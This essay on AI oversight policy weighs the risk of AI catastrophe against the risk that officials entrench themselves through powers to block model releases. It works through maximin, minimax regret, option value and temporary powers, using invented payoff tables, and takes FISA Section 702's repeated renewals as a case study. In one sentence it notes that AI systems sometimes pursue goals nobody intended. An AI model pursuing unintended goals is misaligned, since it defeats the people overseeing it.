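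That answer is good where the biases are errors of judgment, which can go either way, but less convincing where they come from self-interest. A president deciding whether presidents need emergency powers over AI is much more likely to overestimate the need than to underestimate it. The law already takes a precaution against this kind of bias, as Vermeule himself describes. Judges may not hear a case in which they have a financial stake, even without proof that the money influenced them. A similar rule for AI would keep officials who hold a power from deciding how far that power extends or whether they have abused it. The rule is consistent with the mature position because it leaves the weighing to people with less to gain.

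In 2004, a United Nations panel reached a similar conclusion about preventive war. According to Stern and Wiener, it accepted that early action against a distant threat might sometimes be right, but advised any government that wanted to act to bring its evidence to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that allowing one country to decide for itself would mean allowing every country to do so.

A harder problem for the mature position is that some abuses prevent their own correction. Vermeule illustrates this with Plutarch's story of Publicola, a consul of early Rome, whose law allowed anyone to kill a person who was trying to become a tyrant, without a trial, as long as the killer could later prove the crime. Publicola reasoned that a would-be tyrant might become too powerful to put on trial. But such a precaution can itself be dangerous, since a murderer could invent the proof.

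Even-handed weighing works best when people can learn from their mistakes and weigh again. If a legislature underestimates the cost of a pollution rule, it can change the rule, but if it underestimates the chance that a president will use AI oversight to become irremovable, it may never get to reconsider. Vermeule would answer that a legislature can count this irreversibility as an especially grave harm, and that precautions have extreme risks of their own. Both points are correct. The second is obvious for AI, since nobody could reconsider a decision to leave developers alone if it led to human extinction. But both points also make the result depend heavily on estimates of very rare events, which are the hardest estimates to check.

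Turley doubts that the approach works in practice for a related reason. The book never settles which risks count or how much weight each should get, and he worries that the neutral language of risk can hide a preference for strong presidents. If the growth of presidential power threatens the whole constitutional system, he argues, treating it as one risk among many is far from optimal. He adds that some constitutional rules protect things that are valuable in themselves. An analyst who treats the right to free speech only as a way to reduce the risk of bad government misses part of its point.

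A dispute over presidential appointments supports his point. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that presidents may not fill vacancies without the Senate's consent during breaks within a Senate session. Vermeule thought the court had become obsessed with presidential power and ignored the danger of leaving important offices empty. He preferred to allow such appointments during breaks longer than three days, or perhaps about ten. Turley weighed the same considerations and agreed with the court, since temporary officials can usually do the work. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously held the appointments in question invalid, but a majority accepted that presidents may make such appointments during longer breaks, which was closer to Vermeule's rule. Vermeule and Turley had each considered both risks and still disagreed, even though the stakes were far lower and the facts much clearer than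 they are with AI.

This is a serious limitation, but strict precaution has it too, since someone still has to decide which danger to guard against. Vermeule claims only that the mature position improves decisions by removing bad arguments, and concedes that it may seem "thin or even banal." In a debate over AI oversight, the mature position would remove the arguments that any chance of catastrophe justifies any power and that any chance of abuse is reason to refuse all power.

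He suggests one way even a few people who reason like this could matter. If some members of a constitutional convention fear one danger and others fear another, a small group that takes both seriously may cast the deciding votes. The same could happen in Congress if one bloc worried only about AI and another only about the government. If neither bloc had enough votes to pass or defeat a bill without the members in the middle, those members could refuse to support a power to block releases unless the same bill limited it.

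## Choosing by the worst case when both worst cases are catastrophic

To weigh risks as Vermeule recommends, a legislature needs estimates of very rare events, which are the estimates it is least able to check. Under the maximin rule, it can decide without them by choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains maximin with an example from Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Gardiner assumes that nobody knows how likely any of these outcomes is. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome, a slap, is much better than a bullet. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was only one in ten million might reasonably choose A.

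### Gardiner's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for his principles of justice, but he regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner built a core precautionary principle on Rawls's account of those circumstances. It tells people to take precautions against the worst case when three conditions hold:

- They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
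- They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they would reject could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

The threat must also be realistic, which is Gardiner's version of a plausibility threshold. He thought climate change met all three conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. He thought there was a reasonable case that genetically modified crops met them too, and Jon Elster had argued along similar lines against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein remarks that those last two examples now look badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful about adding AI to the list.

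A legislator who feared only an AI catastrophe could argue that AI meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is more doubtful. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. That objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a licensing law, which would sacrifice far fewer of those benefits.

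Gardiner's principle applies only when the cautious option guarantees a minimum people can live with, such as the slap on the wrist in option B. If option B might end in poison instead, it would no longer guarantee that minimum. A legislator who fears both AI and the state is in this position, because neither granting nor withholding oversight powers guarantees a tolerable outcome. Gardiner's principle therefore does not apply to the legislator's choice.

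### Sunstein's conditions and the objections to maximin

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. He allowed four exceptions, but in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis might well lead to the same choice as maximin. In one, the worst case is terrible and fairly likely. In the other, it is very unlikely but so terrible that its expected harm is still high.

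He also saw a role for maximin when a risk has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of stock prices. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the main American index was 50.3 percent, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a maximum of about 16 percent. Wars and pandemics show the same pattern. If AI accidents do too, we could learn little about the chance of an enormous one from a long run of small ones.

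Sunstein's remaining exception is Knightian uncertainty, the case that matters most for AI. In a 2024 article, he defends maximin in that case against several objections.

One objection to maximin is that it is trivial. People who can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for $1 will do so without a theory. Sunstein largely accepts this, and replies that the interesting cases are those in which precaution is expensive. Suppose that one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first because its worst case is better. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is slight and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. People can therefore do a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities if they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

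He also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser disasters, some of which have a 90 percent chance of happening. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing a single catastrophe and have nothing left for the lesser disasters that are very likely to happen.

Economists objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of posing a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin would require the regulator to reject the drug. Sunstein replies that this kind of objection relies on a known probability, while maximin is a rule for people who don't know the probabilities. He concedes that the objection can succeed when people know that the probability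 lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent.

Milton Friedman and other economists objected that people reveal probabilities by choosing, so Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Phillips-Robins applies this objection to government, where even doing nothing is an implicit bet that the benefits will exceed the costs. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He quotes Elster's remark that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

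A legislator has to vote, and the vote usually reveals only a limit on how likely they think a harm is. In the earlier illustration, a power to block AI releases was worth having if it left the chance of entrenched abuse below about 7.1 percent. A vote for the power would show that the legislator puts the chance below that figure, but not whether they believe it is 1 percent or 6 percent, or whether they have good reason to believe either.

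Sunstein agrees that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is, for example, between 1 and 5 percent. He therefore recommends maximin mainly where one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not mean giving up too much.

He also warns that eliminating one worst case may create uncertain risks of its own. He spends much more of the article on lost benefits than on this problem, which is the central one for AI oversight. He ends by supporting strong protective measures against unknown chances of real catastrophe, including from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and adds, "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." That attitude is reasonable if excessive precaution means some lost growth, but not if it might lead to a government that nobody can remove.

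### Maximin in the case for regulating AI

Some legal scholars have used the rule to argue for AI regulation. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) wrote that policymakers facing an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This favors regulation that reduces the risk over waiting for exact figures. Tokson considered AI a prime example and supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI.

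The essay allows that regulation might be wrong on other grounds, for instance if the benefits of the innovation it impedes probably outweigh the harms it prevents. But it does not address whether regulators might abuse their powers. This omission matters little for basic safety requirements, which give officials few opportunities for abuse, but it matters more for *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin 2024), the longer article behind the essay. According to a summary on Arbel's website, the article calls for precautionary regulation, possibly based on maximin, including the licensing and official pre-release review that worry a civil libertarian.

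In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle and on the right to life in human rights treaties. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and Druzin and colleagues would extend that duty to AI.

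Critics of AI regulation often cite Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle, so Druzin and colleagues point out that he made an exception. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat.

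Among the costs of regulation, they consider slower innovation and growth but not entrenched abuse of power. They also leave open what form the regulation should take, although the danger from officials depends largely on that. Yet Sunstein's principle, as they describe it, applies to any catastrophe of unknown probability, including one that a government causes. The right to life is also a reason to guard against both AI and the state, since human rights law, as they explain, developed mainly to protect citizens from the state and forbids governments to kill arbitrarily.

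Tokson and Druzin et al. may still be right to want regulation, but each argument shows only that one option has a terrible worst case. Maximin requires comparing that with the worst case of the other option.

### The dispute over AI risk estimates

Maximin is unnecessary if reliable probabilities are available, but experts disagree about whether they are. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

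The risk of extinction from AI can't be estimated from past cases, as insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, because there is no record of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid, which nobody has observed, because physics connects the frequency of large impacts with the frequency of small ones, but no comparable theory covers AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

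A good track record does not show whom to believe about rare dangers. A forecaster who never gave an event less than a 1 percent chance would greatly exaggerate the rarest dangers but score almost as well overall as a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with one standard scoring method would take about 100 million forecasts.

Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. In late 2023, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median estimate of about 5 percent for the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk was 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is more than 60 times the median of the skilled forecasters in 2022. The gap does not show that the danger has grown that much, because the two groups answered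 different questions, and people who work on preventing extinction are more likely than most to expect it.

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Tokson cited a survey in which, by Tokson's account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. That is hard to reconcile with a median of 5 percent, although the wording of the question can affect the answers. Tokson's better argument is that people can ask separately how likely someone is to build AI more capable than humans, how likely such AI is to have goals that conflict with human interests, and how likely it would then be to wipe humans out. Each question has some relevant history. AI systems already beat people at many narrow tasks and sometimes pursue goals nobody intended, and humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

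This makes an estimate easier to examine but not necessarily more precise. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent (invented figures), their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. That range is enough to show the danger is credible but too wide to settle most policy disputes.

Unreliable estimates also help the case for maximin, because one of Gardiner's conditions for using it is that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Narayanan and Kapoor resist this conclusion because they think a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible, and they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. A reader commented on their essay that nobody can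 be confident in this prediction if nobody can forecast extinction. The reader was right, and policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

Estimates of the risk of entrenched abuse have the same weakness, even though there are more historical cases. Many democracies have agencies that license drugs, banks and broadcasters and still hold free elections, so the danger seems small if we count those agencies. It seems much larger if we count only governments that controlled a powerful tool of surveillance and censorship. Power over frontier AI resembles both groups, and we cannot tell from the records which comparison is better.

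### Two catastrophes in a payoff table

Suppose a legislature must grant or withhold a power to block AI releases. Assume for now that the power always prevents an AI catastrophe, and that officials can entrench themselves only if they have it. The scores in the table are invented: −100 for an AI catastrophe, −90 for entrenched abuse, and −5 for a regulator that does no other harm.

| Choice | AI would cause a catastrophe unless stopped | Officials would use the power to entrench themselves | Neither danger is real | Worst outcome |
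|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Grant | −5 | −90 | −5 | −90 |

Under maximin, the legislature should grant the power, because the worst outcome of granting it, entrenched abuse, scores −90, while the worst outcome of withholding it scores −100. If the legislature scores entrenched abuse at −110 instead, it should withhold the power, even though the facts about AI and officials are the same. Even a change from −99 to −101 would reverse the result. Legislators who adopt maximin to avoid arguing about probabilities will therefore have to argue about which catastrophe is worse.

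Minimax regret is another cautious rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result that any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If AI would have caused a catastrophe, withholding scores −100 when granting would have scored −5, so its regret is 95. If officials would have entrenched themselves, granting scores −90 when withholding would have scored 0, so its regret is 90. The rule therefore selects granting. If tyranny scored −110 instead of −90, the regret of granting would rise to 110 and the rule would select withholding.

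Minimax regret thus also depends on how the losses compare, but its verdict changes when tyranny scores −95 instead of −100. If tyranny scores −97, maximin favors granting the power and minimax regret favors withholding it. They differ because regret measures what the power would gain, which is only 95 points after subtracting the 5-point loss from the regulator itself.

The table's assumptions are too simple. A regulator may fail to recognize a dangerous model, and a few people may use AI to seize the state even if nobody has oversight powers. Both catastrophes are then possible whatever the legislature does, so the worst outcome of either choice is −100. Maximin cannot be used to choose between them, even if the power would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Phillips-Robins makes this objection about pandemics, arguing that maximin cannot be used to choose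 among policies because every policy leaves some chance of the worst case.

Comparing the second-worst outcomes would not help, because −90 is also possible under both choices. If the legislature also subtracts the cost of a regulator that failed to prevent the catastrophe, the worst outcome of granting the power becomes −105. Under maximin, the legislature would then withhold the power just to save the regulator's budget.

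Minimax regret avoids this problem if a catastrophe would happen whatever the legislature chose, because neither choice then causes much regret and the earlier verdicts stand. But each choice could also *cause* either catastrophe. Thieves might steal a dangerous model from a regulator that kept copies, or a company's leaders might carry out a coup that government evaluators would have uncovered. With the original scores, the largest regret is then 100 for granting the power and 95 for withholding it, so the rule favors withholding, again only because of the 5 points subtracted for the regulator. A legislature could exclude the theft as too far-fetched, but the result would depend on where it sets the threshold of plausibility.

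### Catastrophes that people cannot rank

Some people will refuse to say whether extinction is worse than permanent tyranny. They may think the two are incommensurable, meaning that they are bad in such different ways that no common scale exists. This is a serious difficulty for maximin because it relies only on a ranking of outcomes. Sunstein's rough cost-benefit analysis also needs some idea of how much worse one outcome is than another, and he accepts that it fails where people cannot provide one.

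Boyer-Kassem had hoped that incommensurable values would protect the precautionary principle from Peterson's charge of incoherence. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart showed that they do not protect the versions Peterson criticized. Stewart considered only which options are acceptable in a given choice. This method does not require people to rank every option, because two options can both be acceptable without being equally good.

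Stewart's first result concerns a rule that compares options only by their total chance of catastrophe. The rule rejects the option with the higher chance and accepts both if their chances are equal. Suppose two policies each carry a 10 percent chance of tyranny. Under the first, there is a 7 percent chance that the tyranny lasts a century and a 3 percent chance that it lasts a thousand years. Under the second, these figures are reversed. The rule accepts both policies. This contradicts the principle, which almost everyone would accept, that making the worse outcome less likely is an improvement. By that principle, only the first policy is acceptable, because its expected tyranny is shorter.

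The contradiction arises whenever one catastrophe is clearly worse than another, so it does not depend on comparing extinction with tyranny. A legislature that wants only to minimize the chance of "a catastrophe" will therefore sometimes have to ignore how bad the catastrophes are.

The other result concerns Peterson's own precaution condition, which rejects an option that is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe. Stewart's revised version covers options that each have one catastrophic outcome, and it requires only that neither catastrophe be better than the other, not that they be equally bad. Stewart proved that this rule is false if there is even one case in which someone may accept a substantially higher chance of the same catastrophe in return for a better chance of a good result. A strict believer in precaution can consistently deny that any such case exists, but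 would then have to reject some risks that most people think worth taking.

The revised rule is more useful for AI than Peterson's original. A legislator who finds extinction and tyranny impossible to rank could still apply it, provided withholding powers risked only extinction and granting them risked only tyranny. They would choose the policy whose catastrophe was clearly less likely. But that requires comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary, and in reality either policy could lead to either catastrophe.

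### Using the worst case as a second step

Stewart also considers a method, developed by the philosopher Isaac Levi and others, that uses whatever is known about probabilities. It starts with all the probability estimates a reasonable person could hold, and keeps every policy that has the best expected result under at least one of them. It then applies a form of maximin to the remaining policies, selecting the one whose lowest expected result is highest.

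The table applies this to three policies. The figures are invented expected losses, so lower is better. Both catastrophes count as equally bad.

| Policy | AI is the greater danger | Officials are the greater danger | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | 11 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Broad power | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Limited power | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

Suppose the legislature considers only the two extreme estimates. The broad power is best if AI is the greater danger, and granting no power is best if officials are. The limited power is best on neither estimate, so the first step eliminates it. The second step selects the broad power because its largest expected loss is 10, compared with 11 for granting no power.

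The result changes if the legislature accepts that a halfway estimate is also reasonable. The limited power has the lowest expected loss on that estimate, so it passes the first step, and it is chosen in the second because its expected loss never exceeds 7. It would be odd to call both extremes reasonable but everything between them unreasonable, so the limited power is the better-supported choice here. But a debate between people who think only about AI and people who think only about the government could easily overlook the limited power.

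This method also gives the worst case a sensible amount of weight, which depends on the evidence. It selects the best expected result if the evidence supports a single set of probabilities, and its second step is ordinary maximin if the evidence rules out no probabilities. AI oversight is somewhere between these two cases. As evidence about models and regulators narrows the range of reasonable estimates, extreme scenarios should count for less.

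Other philosophers, including Steel and Paul Bartha, instead put avoiding catastrophe ahead of expected benefits. But when every policy risks a catastrophe, they still have to say how the catastrophes compare.

Levi's method does not remove that problem either. Its first step can allow for several reasonable views of how extinction compares with tyranny, and several estimates of how likely each is. But Stewart's account of the second step assumes, for simplicity, that people agree on how good or bad each outcome is. Without that agreement, a legislature may find that a broad power, a limited power and no power at all are each best on some reasonable combination of values and probabilities. It would then have to compare the two catastrophes at least roughly, or choose on some other ground.

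## Irreversible harm on both sides and the value of waiting

A legislature that cannot yet tell which catastrophe is more likely or worse may know more in a few years, so it has a reason to avoid steps it could not reverse. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

### Option value

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers when a society should develop a natural area that it could never restore. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

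Suppose planners can build such a road now or wait ten years (the figures here are invented). Building now brings benefits worth 2 over those ten years. After ten years, the planners will learn whether the road is worth 10 more than the forest or 10 less, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If they simply average the outcomes, the later difference is zero, so they build now for the gain of 2. If they wait, they lose the 2 but can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth more. An even chance of gaining 10 is worth 5, so waiting is better by 3.

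Henry proved that people who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often. This is true even of people who do not mind risk, because the benefit of waiting is being able to use new information.

Waiting helps only if new information will arrive and the step can be delayed. Pindyck (1990) pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most business investment can be delayed and is hard to recover, so firms have reason to wait for news about prices and costs. A firm has less reason to wait if it would lose its market to a rival in the meantime.

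The argument holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it can fail when people strongly dislike changes in their consumption over time. A legislature deciding how broad a regulator's powers should be therefore can't assume that the prospect of learning more always favors narrower powers.

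### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned option value into a legal principle and paired it with another for catastrophic harm. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. An investor does the same when paying a small fee for the right to buy a share next year at today's price. Sunstein's main example was climate change, where early cuts in emissions cost money but leave more choices open if the danger proves severe.

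Sunstein saw that the principle should cover only serious harms, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. Nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis, for example. Precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that replaces its coal plants cannot recover the money if climate change turns out to be mild. Regulators therefore have to compare which options each course of action would close off and how much losing them would matter.

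### Harms and decisions that cannot be undone

The word "irreversible" can describe a harm or a decision. Suppose a regulator licenses a medical chatbot and its advice kills a patient. Nobody can undo the death, but the regulator can withdraw the license the next day. If a developer posts the weights of a harmless poetry model, that decision is irreversible but hurts no one. Option value is a reason to avoid irreversible decisions. A permanent harm may also deserve great weight, but only because of how severe it is.

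Waiting looks safer than it is when people confuse keeping a choice open with preventing irreversible harm. If Congress puts off creating oversight powers, it can still pass the law next year. But in the meantime, a developer may post the weights of a dangerous model, and no later law can recall every copy.

The argument for keeping choices open supports checking AI models before release. When a power could entrench a ruler, the same argument gives a legislature reason to hesitate until it knows it needs that power.

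Neither kind of irreversibility is absolute. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back a weapon design the model has already given someone. Dictators have fallen to revolts, foreign armies and old age, though often after decades of harm.

The two dangers also differ in when they become irreversible. Posting a model's weights for a week is about as hard to undo as posting them for ten years. A law granting a power can be repealed until somebody uses the power to disable the elections or courts that could end it, and each year the law is in force adds some chance of that. A short grant is therefore less risky than a long one, which is the main reason to make the power temporary.

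### A two-period example

These figures are again invented. There is a 20 percent chance that the AI danger is real, and the legislature learns whether it is after the first of two periods. A catastrophe of either kind causes 100 units of harm. If the danger is real, the chance of an AI catastrophe in each period is 10 percent if the government has no power to block releases and 2 percent if it does. Holding that power adds a 1 percent chance of entrenched abuse per period.

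In the first period, the expected loss without the power is 20 percent of 10 percent of 100, or 2.0. With the power, it is 1.4, with 0.4 from AI and 1.0 from officials. In the second period, the legislature knows more. If the danger is real, the expected loss is 3 with the power and 10 without it. If the danger is not real, the expected loss is 1 with the power and 0 without it.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total expected loss |
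|---|---|---|---|
| Never grant the power | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait, then grant it if the danger is real | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Grant it permanently | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Grant it now, to lapse if the danger is unreal | 1.4 | 0.6 + 0.8*r* | 2.0 + 0.8*r* |

Here *r* is the chance that the power stays in force even though the danger has proved unreal.

Waiting is better than granting a permanent power, although a legislature that considered only the first period would grant the power at once. A permanent power commits the country to a second period of risk from officials, and there is an 80 percent chance that the country will get no protection in return. Being able to drop the power is worth 0.8 (2.8 minus 2.0), and being able to create it later is worth 1.4 (4.0 minus 2.6).

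The temporary power is better than waiting if 0.8*r* is less than 0.6, that is, if *r* is below 0.75. On these figures, a legislature should prefer a temporary power even if it will probably outlast its purpose. Adding the losses overcounts slightly, since a catastrophe in the first period may leave nothing to lose in the second. If it always does, the threshold falls to about 0.71.

The result is much more sensitive to the risk of abuse. In the first period, the power reduces the expected loss from AI by 1.6. If the chance of entrenched abuse were 1.6 percent per period instead of 1, the power would bring no net benefit in that period, and waiting would be at least as good even if the power were certain to lapse. At 2 percent, the expected loss is 2.8 with waiting and at least 3.2 with the temporary power. Waiting is also better if the chance stays at 1 percent but entrenched abuse is more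 than 1.6 times as bad as an AI catastrophe.

### Whether the truth arrives in time

The legislature in the example is certain to learn the truth after one period. Suppose instead that it has only an even chance of learning anything. If it learns nothing, it should hold the power in the second period for the same reason that the power was worth holding in the first. The expected harm is then 3.0 from waiting, still 2.8 from a permanent power, and 2.4 + 0.4*r* from a temporary power. The temporary power now beats waiting whatever the value of *r*, because its expected harm is only 2.8 even if it is certain never to lapse. In this example, waiting beats a permanent power only if the chance of learning the truth is above 75 percent.

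People often cite ignorance about AI as a reason to delay legislation. That is a good reason if the ignorance will soon end, but if it will last, the legislature gives up a period of protection and gains nothing by waiting.

A period without a catastrophe is surprisingly weak evidence that the danger isn't real. If the government lacked the power during that period, the chance that the danger is real should fall from 20 percent to about 18. If the government held the power, the chance should hardly fall at all, because the power might have prevented a catastrophe. Better evidence has to come from tests and near misses. METR published its findings on the July break-in the following month, which is fast, but one near miss cannot settle whether the danger is real.

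Some oversight powers would also speed up learning. Government evaluators inside companies would produce new evidence, whereas a power to block releases would mainly protect against harm. This is a reason to grant inspection powers first, although the dangers of inspection itself weaken that reason.

A trial period is less useful for learning whether the legislature can trust officials. Careless or petty officials may reveal themselves early, but an official who hopes to use the power to stay in office has good reason to behave well until the power is permanent.

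### Creating a power in a crisis

The value of waiting also depends on Congress being able to create the power once it knows the danger is real. If Congress fails, the expected loss in the second period is 10 instead of 3. A chance *d* of failure therefore adds 1.4*d* to the expected loss from waiting. If *d* is above one in seven, waiting is worse than even a permanent power.

Congress can act quickly after an attack, as it did with the Patriot Act. The House "kill switch" bill followed the July break-in within the month, but Congress had passed no such law by early December. These two cases prove little, though they fit the common view that legislatures respond faster to disasters than to warnings. This tendency would be a serious weakness if the first AI disaster were very large. A new regulator would also need people who can test models, and Congress cannot create that expertise by passing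 a law.

Hamilton's argument about improvised powers suggests that writing laws in a hurry has its own risks. If a law written in a crisis carried a 2 percent chance of entrenched abuse per period instead of 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting would be 2.8, the same as from a permanent power that Congress had adopted calmly. At 3 percent, it would be 3.0.

Sunstein's principle supports a less burdensome way to keep the choice open. Congress could pay for evaluators now, define which models a law would cover and set up procedures for appeal, but leave the power to block releases to a later vote. If Congress would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of acting too late, preparations that removed that chance would be worth up to 0.42 on the scale where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. The later vote matters because if the president could activate the power alone, it would be a temporary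 power whose start date the president chose.

### The expiry dates of Section 702

The remaining assumption is that temporary powers lapse. American surveillance law is a well-documented test of it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant.

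According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Bush administration began this surveillance after the September 11 attacks, outside the existing legal framework, which it considered too burdensome. The program became public in 2005. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law meant to last 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and that July Congress enacted Section 702, which also had an expiry date.

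Congress had renewed Section 702 four times by April 2024, setting a new expiry date each time. It added two short extensions in the spring of 2026 (Brennan Center, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, 2026). The section lapsed on June 12, 2026, almost 19 years after Congress approved a 180-day measure.

Even then the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and in March a court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, therefore expected collection to go on until March 2027. Companies have little choice about cooperating. When Yahoo refused an order during the gap in 2008, the surveillance court made it comply.

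Supporters of the program acted before those orders ran out. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law.

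*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to pass the Section 702 measure before the newly elected members arrived, by attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before then because he expected "a very different 702" from the new Congress. By mid-November the two chambers had not decided whether to include the measure in the defense bill.

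### What the renewals imply for AI

This history does not show that *r* is close to 1, because *r* is the chance that a power survives after the danger has proved unreal, and nobody has shown that terrorism and foreign espionage are unreal. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). A defender can argue that Congress kept renewing the power because the country still needed it.

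The history is more useful for showing why a power might persist without good reason. In almost two decades, the two sides never agreed on whether the danger still justified the power. The same could easily happen with AI, where officials could credit every quiet year to their own vigilance. Supporters can also put a renewal into a bill that legislators dare not reject. And a power can outlast its expiry date through orders that officials obtained earlier.

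Section 702 eventually lapsed, but not because of new evidence about the threat. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) explains that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. A civil libertarian would say the expiry date worked as intended, since it let members of Congress withhold a power from someone they did not trust with it. An AI specialist would notice that a power can also lapse while the danger it addresses is real.

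The example can include that mistake. If the danger is real and the power lapses anyway, the expected loss in the second period rises from 3 to 10. A 20 percent chance of such a lapse adds 0.28 to the expected loss from the temporary power, which is then better than waiting only if *r* is below 0.40. This comparison assumes that Congress would have no trouble creating the power after waiting. If Congress were as likely to fail to create the power as to fail to renew it, the two risks would cancel out and the threshold would return to 0.75.

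Expiry dates can also lead legislators to improve a power without ending it. Congress has amended Section 702 mainly when renewing it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and tightened control of FBI searches involving politicians, the media and religious groups. But it also extended the surveillance to international drug trafficking and widened the range of companies that must assist. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The fall was not all due to Congress, because the 2024 law partly codified procedures that the FBI already had.

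Such improvements could matter more than whether the power lapses. Suppose the temporary power in the example never lapses (*r* = 1), but the first review halves the risk of abuse in the second period. The total expected loss is then 2.3, still lower than the 2.6 for waiting.

The long use of Section 702 also did not lead to entrenched abuse of power in the United States, but that is mildly reassuring at best. If such a power carried a 1 percent chance of entrenched abuse each year, a country would have an 83 percent chance of avoiding it for 18 years. At 5 percent a year, the chance would still be 40 percent.

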